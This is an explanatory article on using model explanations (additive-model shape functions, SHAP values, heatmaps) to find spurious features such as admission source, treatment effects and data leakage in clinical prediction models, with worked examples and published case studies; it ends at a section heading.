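# Using model explanations to find spurious features, and retraining models so that they stop relying on them

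## What a spurious feature is and why clinical models learn them

A spurious feature, or shortcut, is an input that predicts the target in a model's training data through a relationship that will not hold, or should not be used, where the model is deployed. Hospital records contain many possible examples. How a patient reached the ward, when a doctor ordered a blood test and which drugs were already on the chart can all predict death or disease, but how well they do so depends on how the particular hospital runs. Researchers look for such features with explanation methods, which show what inputs a model's predictions depend on, and then retrain the model under a constraint so that it stops relying on those features.

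### How training picks up a spurious feature

A predictive model takes features, which are recorded properties of a case such as age or blood pressure, and estimates a target, such as the probability that a patient dies in hospital. A loss function gives each prediction a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from what happened. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average penalty over past cases with known outcomes as small as possible (empirical risk minimisation). It tends to give weight to any feature that lowers this average, whether the feature reflects the patient's illness or the hospital's practices.

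Suppose, to take an invented example, that a hospital has records of 1,000 patients. Of these, 200 came by transfer from another hospital, and 60 of them died. Of the other 800, 40 died. The only feature is a simple form of admission source, the recorded route by which a patient reached the hospital: x is 1 for a transfer and 0 for anyone else. A logistic model computes the log-odds of death as a + bx. The odds of death are 60/140 among transfers and 40/760 among the rest, so training arrives at

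a = ln(40/760) ≈ −2.94

b = ln(60/140) − ln(40/760) ≈ 2.10

and the model predicts a 30% risk for a transfer and 5% for everyone else. The usual penalty for such a model is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A model without the feature would predict 10% for all 1,000 patients and have an average log loss of 0.325. With the feature the average falls to 0.281, so the feature stays.

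At a second hospital, transfers are routine and 5% of transferred patients die, but the model still predicts 30%. Its average log loss on these patients is 0.40, compared with 0.22 for the cruder model that predicts 10% for everyone, so the feature that helped at the first hospital makes predictions worse at the second. This difference between the hospitals is a distribution shift, which means that the features and the target occur together in different proportions in the training data and in the data the model is used on.

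An explanation describes what in the input a prediction depends on. Here the coefficient is a complete explanation, because arriving by transfer adds 2.10 to the log-odds and nothing else varies. No single coefficient can explain a model with hundreds of features in this way, so explanation methods give approximations. One example is an attribution, a score for how much one feature contributed to one prediction. In either case, someone who knows how transfers work has to review the explanation and object to the model's reliance on them.

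Real models may favour spurious features even though better ones are usually available. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey led from the Technical University of Darmstadt, gives several reasons. The training task specifies which answers are right but not how to reach them. Training also tends to favour features that are easier to learn or less noisy. Admission source is a single clean field, whereas the severity of an illness is spread across dozens of noisy measurements, so a model could plausibly learn to rely on admission source instead. The survey also separates a spurious correlation in the data from a model's reliance on it. This distinction matters for detection because a model may not rely on a spurious correlation that is present in its data.

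### Sites and care processes

In real data, too, the risk associated with transfer varies from place to place. *Effect of Inter-Hospital Transfer on Mortality* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2.96 million adults admitted through emergency departments in South Korea. Among transferred patients, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 4.8% of the others, and a smaller difference remained after adjustment for age, vital signs and other variables. *Admission Route and In-Hospital Mortality Among Trauma Patients* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse at a trauma centre in Busan, also in South Korea. Among its 2,464 admissions from 2022 to 2024, 12.0% of transferred patients died, compared with 18.6% of those who came straight from the scene. Jung and colleagues point out that a transferred patient has to survive the first hospital and the journey, so some of the worst injured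 never enter the transferred group.

If the one-feature model above were fitted to the raw counts from these two studies, its coefficient would be about +0.38 nationwide and −0.52 in Busan. The opposite signs show that "transferred" has no stable meaning as a risk factor, because the field records a decision that depends on local referral rules, distances and which patients live long enough to travel. The populations differ (all emergencies in one, injuries in the other), so the comparison doesn't prove that any deployed model has failed.

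Laboratory records also reflect what doctors suspected, because they include the order for a test as well as its result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured the two separately for 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common tests, the presence of an order was significantly associated with survival three years later. For 118 of the 174 tests where they could compare the two, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival of 85.4%, compared with 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Whether the patient was in a ward or a clinic explained only part of the association between the hour and survival.

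*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021) gives an indication of how much of a model's accuracy could come from this kind of signal. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using demographic and admission details and the charges from the first day. Charges record what staff did (a chest X-ray, two troponin tests, a dose of aspirin) but contain no test results or vital signs. They scored the models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For death in hospital, this is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The charge-based model reached 0.89 for death in hospital, compared with 0.95 for a published benchmark that used the full medical record. The figures were 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission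 within 30 days, and 0.82 and 0.86 for long stays.

The benchmark came from other patients at two hospitals, so the gap is only a rough guide to what physiology adds. Even so, a model can achieve most of its performance from clinicians' actions alone. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how this could cause errors. A doctor who suspects a dangerous condition orders a test and rules the condition out when the result is normal, but the model keeps reporting a high risk because the test was ordered. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out why, the data become even less like the training data. Developers of newer models still have to account for this problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists frequent testing of sicker patients and orders prompted by suspicion among its sources of bias, and includes control analyses of how much the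 pattern of measurement contributes.

### The treatment paradox

In the treatment paradox, a real risk factor looks protective because patients who have it receive more intensive treatment. The best-known case is a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death because intensive hospital care had kept such patients alive. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the fact that such a model estimates risk "under current care". A patient may be at low risk because current care includes an effective treatment, so a low estimate is not a reason to withhold that treatment.

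The treatment can also start after the model makes its prediction. QRISK3 estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and British general practitioners use it when deciding whether to start a patient on statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those ten years. As van Geloven and colleagues note, someone can therefore appear to be low-risk because similar people went on to take statins.

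A helpful treatment can also look harmful. A cardiovascular model from New Zealand, built on data from more than 400,000 primary-care patients, estimates a five-year risk of 11% for a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. Changing only the medication field to "no" lowers the estimate to 8%. This is not a reason to stop her medication. The likely explanation is that the model leaves out earlier high blood pressure, which both led to the prescription and raised the risk.

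Finding a coefficient with the wrong sign in an explanation is a reason to investigate, but identifying the cause takes medical and causal knowledge. In a British model of death from covid-19, with records of more than 17 million adults, current smoking appeared protective, and French policymakers nearly left smokers out of their shielding measures as a result. Treatment probably does not explain this error. Van Geloven and colleagues suspect that the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, and that part of the harm of smoking was therefore attributed to that variable.

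### Leakage

Leakage means that the training inputs contain information that would not be available when the prediction is made. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of predicting whether a patient will be diagnosed with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next 24 hours. In many records, the drugs for treating sepsis appear before the diagnosis, because doctors start treatment when they suspect sepsis and enter the formal diagnosis later. A model can then predict sepsis very well from the drugs. But a warning is useful only before doctors suspect sepsis, when the drugs are not yet in the record.

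Timing distinguishes leaks from features that reflect care processes. A troponin order placed an hour after the prediction is a leak, but one placed an hour before is legitimately available to the model, even if it mostly reflects the doctor's opinion. Developers can struggle to tell which they have because hospital systems often record when someone entered an item rather than when the event happened, or record only the date.

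### Why testing on the same data source does not help

Developers normally set aside a random share of the patients before training and measure the model's accuracy on this held-out data afterwards. This shows whether the model has memorised its training cases, but not whether it relies on a spurious feature whose link to the target is the same in the training and held-out data.

In the invented example, 200 held-out patients from the first hospital would include about 40 transfers. The model predicts 12 deaths among the transfers, and about 12 occur. Its AUC is about 0.72 in both training and test, and dropping the feature would lower it to 0.5. On this evidence, the feature looks valuable and the model looks well calibrated. A larger sample from the same hospital would only make the estimate of the 30% death rate among transfers more precise.

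Leakage passes the same check because the held-out records contain the same early drug entries, which inflate the test score. With the treatment paradox, held-out patients received the same protective care as those in training, so the model's low risk predictions are accurate for them too. Validation can even make a better model look worse. The simulation study *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* examines a model that predicts patients' risk if they don't receive a certain treatment, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to start it. If some patients in the validation data received the treatment and it worked, fewer of them fall ill than the model predicted, so a correct model appears to overestimate risk.

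Testing a model across a difference that matters is more informative. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients in general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model, a recurrent neural network with 91 features, predicted death in hospital within two weeks. They split the patients in ways that seemed likely to cause problems, including by whether a patient had come from a nursing home or from another acute care institution. For each split, they trained the model on one side and tested whether the distribution of its outputs differed on the other. The test doesn't need outcomes, which helps when deaths are rare and take time to accumulate.

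Both kinds of admission source produced a detectable shift, but the patient's sex did not. Models from academic hospitals transferred well to community hospitals. Models from community hospitals did not transfer well to academic ones, and their AUC fell by 0.05 among patients aged 65 or over. Subasri and colleagues suggest that the larger number of nursing-home admissions at community hospitals may partly explain this. When the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, changed at one hospital, the AUC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26. A switch to a more sensitive troponin assay at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift.

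These results support treating admission source as an unstable variable, but the study does not separate its effect from those of other patient characteristics. Patients from nursing homes differ from others in age, frailty and much else, and any of those differences could make a model less accurate even if it never used the admission field. The study's remedy was to retrain on data from the new hospital or the recent past, which worked better than leaving the model unchanged during the covid-19 pandemic. But this retraining replaces old correlations with current ones, so the model may depend on local routines as much as before.

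### Spurious for what purpose

Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the model is used for. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths among next year's patients at the first invented hospital has good reason to include transfer, because the death rate among transferred patients will stay at about 30% if referral habits don't change. But a triage nurse at the same hospital with one intensive care bed left should not rank a stable transferred patient above a direct arrival in shock, which is what the one-feature model would do.

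Comparisons between hospitals should take admission source into account. Relias Media's *The Downside of Accepting Critically Ill Patients in Transfer* summarises a study by Rosenberg and colleagues in which admission source strongly predicted death in a medical intensive care unit, independently of other factors. A league table that adjusts for diagnosis and severity but not for admission source will therefore tend to penalise a hospital for accepting transfers.

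Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, include this dependence in their definition of a shortcut. They draw the causes and effects around a prediction as a graph, in which two variables are statistically associated if an open path of arrows connects them. A feature is a shortcut if at least one open path between it and the target is not preserved between the training setting and the settings where the model will be used. Their example is a chest X-ray model for covid-19 trained at four hospitals. Some of the hospitals treat more covid-19 patients than others, so a hospital's watermark on the image predicts the disease. At a fifth hospital with no watermark, that path does not exist. Cloudy patches in the lung remain informative at every hospital because the infection causes them.

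The target may influence a spurious feature, the two may share a common cause, or the feature may influence the target in only one setting. Transfer could involve the last two, because severe illness leads to both transfers and deaths, and the journey itself may add delays and garbled handovers, as Song and colleagues suggest. The treatment paradox also fits if the decision to send a patient home counts as part of the setting, because that decision removes the treatment that accounted for the association.

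Bellamy and colleagues describe their classification as informal, and they don't specify how much a path may change before it stops counting as conserved. They nonetheless conclude that, given enough data, training discards features with no connection to the target but keeps both shortcuts and sound features, and that only causal knowledge about the places where a model will be used can tell the two apart. They propose that experts identify the shortcuts and exclude them before training, for example by cropping out the watermarks. This works for shortcuts that an expert can name in advance, but a model can also learn from traces that different manufacturers' X-ray scanners leave in the image, which people cannot see.

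## Finding spurious features in models of patient records

An expert can exclude a shortcut before training only if someone has already thought of it. Hospital records have hundreds of fields, so developers often train a model first and then examine what it relies on. They can either choose a type of model simple enough for a person to read in full, or train whichever model predicts best and then compute attributions for its predictions.

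### Additive models and shape functions

A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate contribution from each feature. The version that researchers have used most on patient records, often written GA2M, also includes some pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

E[y] is the expected value of the target, which for death is its probability, and g is a link function, here the log-odds. The constant β0 sets a baseline. Each fj is a shape function, a curve showing how one feature's value raises or lowers the predicted risk, and each fij is a surface that does the same for two features together. Logistic regression is the special case with no pairs and only straight lines. In a GAM the curves can bend, jump or change direction, but a feature still affects the prediction only through its own curve and the surfaces for the few pairs it belongs to. Plots of the curves and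 surfaces therefore show the whole model exactly.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, first fit the single-feature curves. They then rank pairs of features by how much they would reduce the remaining errors and keep the best few, using cross-validation to decide how many. Each curve is a sum of many shallow decision trees, which can reproduce a sudden step that a smooth curve would blur. They repeat the training on resampled sets of patients and show the spread of the results as error bars. They also shift every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero.

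In the invented hospital, where 20% of patients are transfers, the shape function for admission source has two values. After the shift, these are +1.68 for transfers and −0.42 for everyone else, and the baseline moves from −2.94 to −2.52. The value for transfers is 2.10 higher in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of death by about eight.

A reader inspecting a curve first checks against medical knowledge whether risk rises where it should, then looks for values where the curve jumps or reverses. The error bars and a histogram of patients along the axis show whether such a pattern rests on more than a handful of cases. If it does, someone who knows the hospital has to work out what else changes at that value, such as a treatment, a referral rule or a way of recording data. Caruana and colleagues draw all single-feature curves on the same vertical scale so that readers can compare their sizes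 quickly. They keep features in their familiar clinical groups when a model has fewer than about 50 terms, and sort the terms by importance when it has many more.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients needed hospital care and which could safely stay at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

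The rule described the data correctly, but it reflected the treatment paradox. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to allocate beds would have sent home patients who needed admission to survive.

The researchers could not inspect what the neural networks had learned, but they assumed it included the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, including removing the asthma feature. They rejected the networks because there might be similar errors that no rule had exposed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The project used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma effect, but as a visible coefficient that anyone could change.

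Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets two decades later. It has 46 features and covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.854 for the version without pairs, 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, but on these data using a readable model did not reduce accuracy. Some of the additive model's advantage came from the detail in its curves. When the researchers replaced continuous measurements with the ranges that medical experts had drawn up for the original project, the AUC fell by about 0.01.

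The model had 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as before. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also seek or receive care earlier and get more aggressive treatment, but they treat this as a question to investigate. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) analysed the same pneumonia data and found that the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease.

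Other curves reflected how the hospitals kept their records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no patients in that range. The dataset listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, meaning that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. A value of zero for blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a marker of kidney function, lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen and Tan, 2023) uses additive models to learn why values are missing and to detect the risks of filling the gaps with estimates.

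The 46 features include admission through the emergency room and admission from a nursing home. Caruana and colleagues plotted 28 of the 56 terms, but not these two, so readers can't tell from the best-known demonstration of the method whether admission source had a plausible effect in the model.

### Jumps in risk at round numbers

Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so treatment can only raise or lower the difference in predicted risk between patients with and without it. For a laboratory measurement, treatment can change the shape of the curve that relates the measurement to predicted risk. Doctors often start a treatment when a result passes a round number, and Lengerich and colleagues looked for the effects of this practice on predicted risk.

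They began with simulations. Suppose a patient's risk without treatment rises steadily with some blood measurement, treatment lowers that risk, and doctors treat everyone above a threshold. If the threshold is too high, risk keeps climbing among untreated patients just below it and then drops abruptly at the threshold. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the drop becomes a hump. A model that fits the data accurately will reproduce the drop or the hump.

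To search for such patterns automatically, they trained additive models from boosted trees and applied two tests to each curve. For a jump, they replaced the step with a short straight line and measured how much worse the altered curve fitted the outcomes:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

Here f is the original curve and f̃ is the straightened one, so a large T is evidence of a real step. To find reversals, they looked for places where the slope changes sign, and kept only the peaks because a dip in the middle of a curve usually marks the healthy range.

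In the pneumonia data, predicted risk fell when creatinine, another marker of kidney function, rose above 5 mg/dL, which indicates advanced kidney failure. The researchers then compared three versions of MIMIC, a database of about three decades of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. In all three, risk fell once blood sodium passed 150 mEq/L, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Treatment records in the latest version, which covers 76,540 hospitalisations, show that patients with sodium this high received more water and electrolyte replacement. In the same data, risk from creatinine peaked between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6.

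Some of these patterns have weakened. The steps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother over the decades, although the step at 80 remained. BUN had a much stronger effect in the oldest records than in the newest. But the creatinine reversal grew stronger between the second and third versions.

The treatment records make this explanation more convincing than the one for chest pain in the pneumonia study, where the researchers had only a suspicion. But the records show only that treatment and risk change at similar values. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies would be needed to establish the cause, and that sparse data can produce some apparent jumps. Whatever the cause, this is a practical problem for anyone auditing a triage model, because a model trained on these records will rank some patients with severe sodium disturbances below patients with moderate ones.

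### Where shape functions can mislead

A shape function shows exactly what the model computes, but the same data can support a different curve. If developers add or remove a feature and retrain, the curves for correlated features change. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) gives the example of asthma. If the model gained another feature closely correlated with asthma, the asthma term would probably reverse to show an increased risk, and the apparent protection would move to the new feature. A reader who checked only the asthma curve would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

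Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared several training algorithms for additive models and found that equally accurate models can have different or even contradictory shape functions. An odd curve from one algorithm is therefore better evidence about that model than about the patients. Chang and colleagues also found that models using only a few features can miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups of patients unfairly. However, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a doctor can look at every curve in a small model but may be overwhelmed by a large one.

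Errors like the asthma term are hard to find in the second model that Caruana and colleagues built, which had more than 4,000 terms. It predicted readmission within 30 days from 3,956 features and was trained on 195,901 patients. Nobody could read all the terms, so the researchers sorted them separately for each patient, starting with those that raised the risk most. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from the number of inpatient stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, ten in the past six months and four in the past three. The list makes the prediction easy to understand, but an error like the asthma term would appear at the other end because it lowers the predicted risk.

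### SHAP values for black-box models

In boosted trees and neural networks, a single curve can't show a feature's effect, because each feature can interact with many others. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP values for such models. SHAP values adapt the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among them.

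Imagine revealing a patient's features one at a time. Before any are known, the best guess is the average prediction. Each new feature moves the guess, and the last one brings it to the model's actual prediction. How far a feature moves the guess may depend on what is already known, so the Shapley value averages its effect over every possible order:

φj = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

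M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features other than j. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. The resulting values add up exactly to the gap (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*). Features that contribute equally to every set receive equal values, and a feature that never changes the expected prediction receives zero.

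For a linear model with independent features, the formula becomes very short. Revealing xj replaces its average, E[xj], with its actual value in the sum and has no effect on the other terms. The guess therefore moves by the same amount in every order, and so does the average over orders:

φj = βj(xj − E[xj])

In the transfer example, the coefficient is 2.10 and the average of x is 0.2. The SHAP value is 2.10 × (1 − 0.2), or about +1.68, for a transferred patient and 2.10 × (0 − 0.2), or about −0.42, for any other patient. The average log-odds is −2.52. Adding 1.68 gives about −0.85, which corresponds to the model's 30% risk for transferred patients, and subtracting 0.42 gives −2.94, which corresponds to its 5% risk for other patients. Developers usually summarise a feature's importance as its mean absolute SHAP value, which here is 0.2 × 1.68 + 0.8 × 0.42, or 0.67.

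The values +1.68 and −0.42 are also the two heights of the shape function. In any additive model without pairwise terms, if the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value for a patient is the height of its centred curve at that patient's value. In a model with interactions, two patients with the same creatinine level can have different SHAP values for creatinine, so plotting SHAP values against creatinine gives scattered points instead of a line.

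An exact calculation uses every subset of the features. The 46 features of the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion subsets, so software has to approximate. Kernel SHAP, a widely used method, samples the subsets and fills in the unknown features with values from other patients, as though the features were independent, which they rarely are in patient records.

### A misplaced window and a priest's visit

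*Supporting long-term condition management* (Burns, Cushing and colleagues, 2024) describes an error revealed by a SHAP plot. The team was developing a model, an ensemble of boosted trees, for the health service in Glasgow to predict which patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) would return to hospital within 90 days. The data came from a set of about 57,500 patients with COPD, and 36% of the admissions in the training data were followed by another within 90 days.

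Data scientists showed the plot to clinicians in a dedicated session. One feature was the patient's longest hospital stay for a respiratory illness in the past year. Longer stays lowered the predicted risk of readmission, which surprised the clinicians because long stays usually indicate serious disease. The data scientists found that they had defined the target incorrectly, starting the 90-day window on the day of admission instead of the day of discharge. A patient who stayed for 90 days or longer was still in hospital when the window closed and could not count as readmitted. The model had correctly learned this pattern from faulty labels. The team fixed the definition before the model reached clinical use.

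Testing the model on held-out patients would have been little help, because their labels had the same faults. Burns and colleagues think that without the plot the error might have gone unnoticed, and the model could have missed a group at high risk. The clinicians could see the direction of the effect because the plot showed each patient as a dot, placed to the right or left according to the SHAP value and coloured according to whether the feature's value was high or low. They also had a firm expectation to compare it with. Similar sessions for the team's model of death within 12 months revealed no obvious bias, which may mean that there was none or that nothing looked odd enough to question.

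A model may also depend on a feature that anyone could recognise as unsuitable from its name. In *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020) deliberately avoided selecting variables and gave a recurrent neural network every charted event, laboratory result and fluid output from the first 48 hours of 21,143 intensive care stays. After they divided the numerical values into bands, there were 31,913 possible inputs. The network reached an AUC of 0.85 for predicting death in hospital, compared with 0.72 and 0.76 for two standard severity scores.

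The network combined each hour's events using a learned weight for each input, so the inputs could be ranked by weight without SHAP. Instructions about resuscitation, the assignment of consent to a next of kin and a visit by a priest were among the events most indicative of death. All three reflect a judgement by staff or family that the patient may be dying. They do help predict death, but they add little for a doctor who already shares that judgement. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, add that if the pattern of religious visits changed, the model could misjudge patients' chances of survival and lead staff to act too slowly or intervene needlessly.

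Deasy and colleagues suggest that a clinician could ignore such entries and move on to the next most important events. This would make the explanation more useful, but the predicted risk would still depend on the priest's visit. The ranking also contained entries that meant very little. In one patient's thirteenth hour, when staff had recorded only six readings, the entries ranked highly included one for the hospital service and one for no known drug allergies.

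### What a ranking by importance hides

Many published models come with little more than a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values, which doesn't show the direction of each feature's effect. If transfer had a coefficient of −2.10 instead of +2.10, its importance would still be 0.67. A doctor who assumed that asthma raised the risk would be reassured to see it among the top features of a pneumonia model, even if the model had learned that it lowered the risk. An importance ranking did hide reversed effects in a bladder cancer model.

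A highly ranked feature may also look like a medical finding when it is a sign of a problem in the data. *Prediction of 30-day mortality for ICU patients with Sepsis-3* reports that the total length of the hospital stay had the largest SHAP values, and that longer stays went with lower predicted mortality. But nobody knows the length of a stay until it ends, and a patient who dies on the second day cannot have a long one. For a prediction made during the stay, this would be leakage. The paper presents the result as an insight and describes how it helped to refine the model, whereas the Glasgow team saw a similar pattern and asked what was wrong with the data. In a Chilean model of death from pneumonia, *Integrating the Hospital Frailty Risk Score into Explainable Machine Learning*, length of stay ranks second with a mean absolute value of 0.35, behind frailty at 0.66 and ahead of age at 0.14.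 The chart shows only the size of each value, so readers cannot tell whether long stays raise or lower the predicted risk.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose that the invented hospital's records also contain a field for the name of the referring hospital, which staff fill in only for transferred patients, so that whether it is filled in exactly matches the transfer flag. A training method that discourages large coefficients will divide the effect equally, giving each field a coefficient of 1.05. The predictions do not change, but each field now has an importance of only 0.34. With ten copies, each would score 0.07 and could drop out of a chart of the top 20 features, even though the model relied on transfer as heavily as before. Real proxies are less exact, but a transfer can leave traces in many fields, including the ward, the time of arrival and the tests already done.

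The attributions also depend on how the software handles the correlation. Suppose instead that the model uses only the transfer flag and gives the copy a coefficient of zero. If the software treats the two fields as independent, a transferred patient has SHAP values of +1.68 for the flag and zero for the copy. If it uses the true conditional expectation, whichever field comes first in the order receives all the credit, because each field determines the other. Averaging over the two orders then gives +0.84 to each.

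Aas and colleagues regard the conditional version as correct and warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. The conditional version is better for finding out which fields carry the information behind a prediction. Someone deciding which field to delete may prefer the first version, because it gives no credit to a field that the model doesn't use. However, the first version tests the model on impossible patients, such as a transfer with no referring hospital, and a flexible model's output for them may mean little. Aas and colleagues also propose adding together the SHAP values of features that depend on each other. The total for the two transfer fields is +1.68 under both versions, regardless of how training divided the coefficient between them, but the analyst has to recognise that the fields belong together.

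These difficulties may partly explain why there seems to be no well-documented published case in which an explanation led a team to identify admission source as spurious, despite its instability between hospitals. *Mortality prediction of patients in intensive care units using machine learning algorithms* reports a related result. Its SHAP analysis placed admission for medical reasons among the top predictors of death in one of three patient cohorts. However, that feature records why patients came rather than where they came from, and its high rank alone does not make it spurious. The top predictors also differed between models trained on data from different hospitals, which could reflect differences in local practice, in the patients or in how training divided the credit among related features.

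### Using language models to read the explanations

Reviewing dozens of curves takes clinicians' time, and researchers have begun to give some of the work to language models. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, turned shape functions into text and gave them to GPT-4 one at a time. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. When they asked about surprising patterns in the pneumonia model's creatinine curve, it pointed to the drops in risk above about 5 and 10.4 mg/dL. As possible reasons, it gave the small number of patients at those levels and more aggressive care. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful.

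GPT-4 could have been repeating general medical knowledge, so the researchers also tested it on altered curves. When they swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the *Titanic*, GPT-4 described the altered curve correctly and called the result counterintuitive.

A much larger test used a newer language model and no curves. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a stroke trial, including additive models, boosted trees and neural networks. They made 24 copies with one planted flaw each: a group of patients with too low a predicted risk, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or an abrupt step. GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and see the predictions. It audited each copy three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on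 the copy with the smallest reversed effect. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaws found all 24.

The language model also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed a test of whether the model being examined showed the described behavior, on average, by a meaningful amount. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that the program could not find in the model. Additive models drew the most reports, an average of 22.5 per run, because curves built from trees consist of steps. The planted flaw was first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs, so a reviewer would have known where to start. But the flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds to look for, so the study does not show how well the method would find a type of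 error that the prompt did not name.

Liu and Yang also looked for relationships that a doctor would not expect. The unaltered models yielded 601, of which 11% were also found in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. Many of the surprising relationships in a flexible model may therefore be noise, and checking them on new patients is a sensible way to discard those that are. However, a shortcut such as the asthma effect would also pass this check if later patients received the same care.

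## Finding spurious features in models of images and sound

In a table of patient records, the creatinine column means the same thing for every patient, so a developer can plot its effect on the model's predictions and show the curve to a doctor. A pixel position in an image has no such fixed meaning. The pixel in row 40, column 100 of a chest X-ray may show lung in one patient, a rib in another and the edge of a metal marker in a third, so a developer learns very little from its average importance across patients.

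*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) treats explaining a neural network as translation. The network computes with pixel values and activations (the outputs of its internal units), whereas people think about stripes, ribs and markers. A useful explanation has to combine the evidence from many pixels into something a person can recognise, such as a region, a group of similar images, a named concept or an altered picture.

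### Heatmaps

A heatmap is a picture of attributions over the pixels of an image. Software computes it from a trained network, one image and the class to explain. The simplest kind uses gradients. If hk(x) is the network's score for class k, the attribution of the pixel at position (a, b) is

∂hk(x) / ∂xa,b

or how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This measures sensitivity to a small change, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score.

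Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. It starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. At each step it divides the relevance Rj of a unit j among the units i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions zij:

Ri = Σj ( zij / Σi zij ) Rj

If a unit has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel attributions add up to the network's score.

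A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which feature of that part did. A bright patch over a lung could mean that the model responded to cloudy tissue or to the image's contrast in that area. Each heatmap also covers only one image, so a reviewer may look through dozens without seeing an image that contains the spurious feature. In a controlled test by Kim and colleagues, people who used heatmaps to judge which of two cues mattered more to the model did little better than chance.

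### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object, and both recognised horses very well in the test set. On some photographs, the network's heatmap was brightest over the horse and rider, while the other model's was brightest over a small tag in the lower left corner that named the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Nobody had noticed the tags, because people rarely look through a whole dataset of that size.

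The researchers then removed the tag from horse pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but hardly affected the network's. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

The test photographs had the same tags, so the classifier's reliance on them showed up in the explanation and not in its test accuracy. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the classifier to miss horses in the real world, but their evidence comes from the edited pictures, not from a test on another collection.

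### Grouping heatmaps with SpRAy

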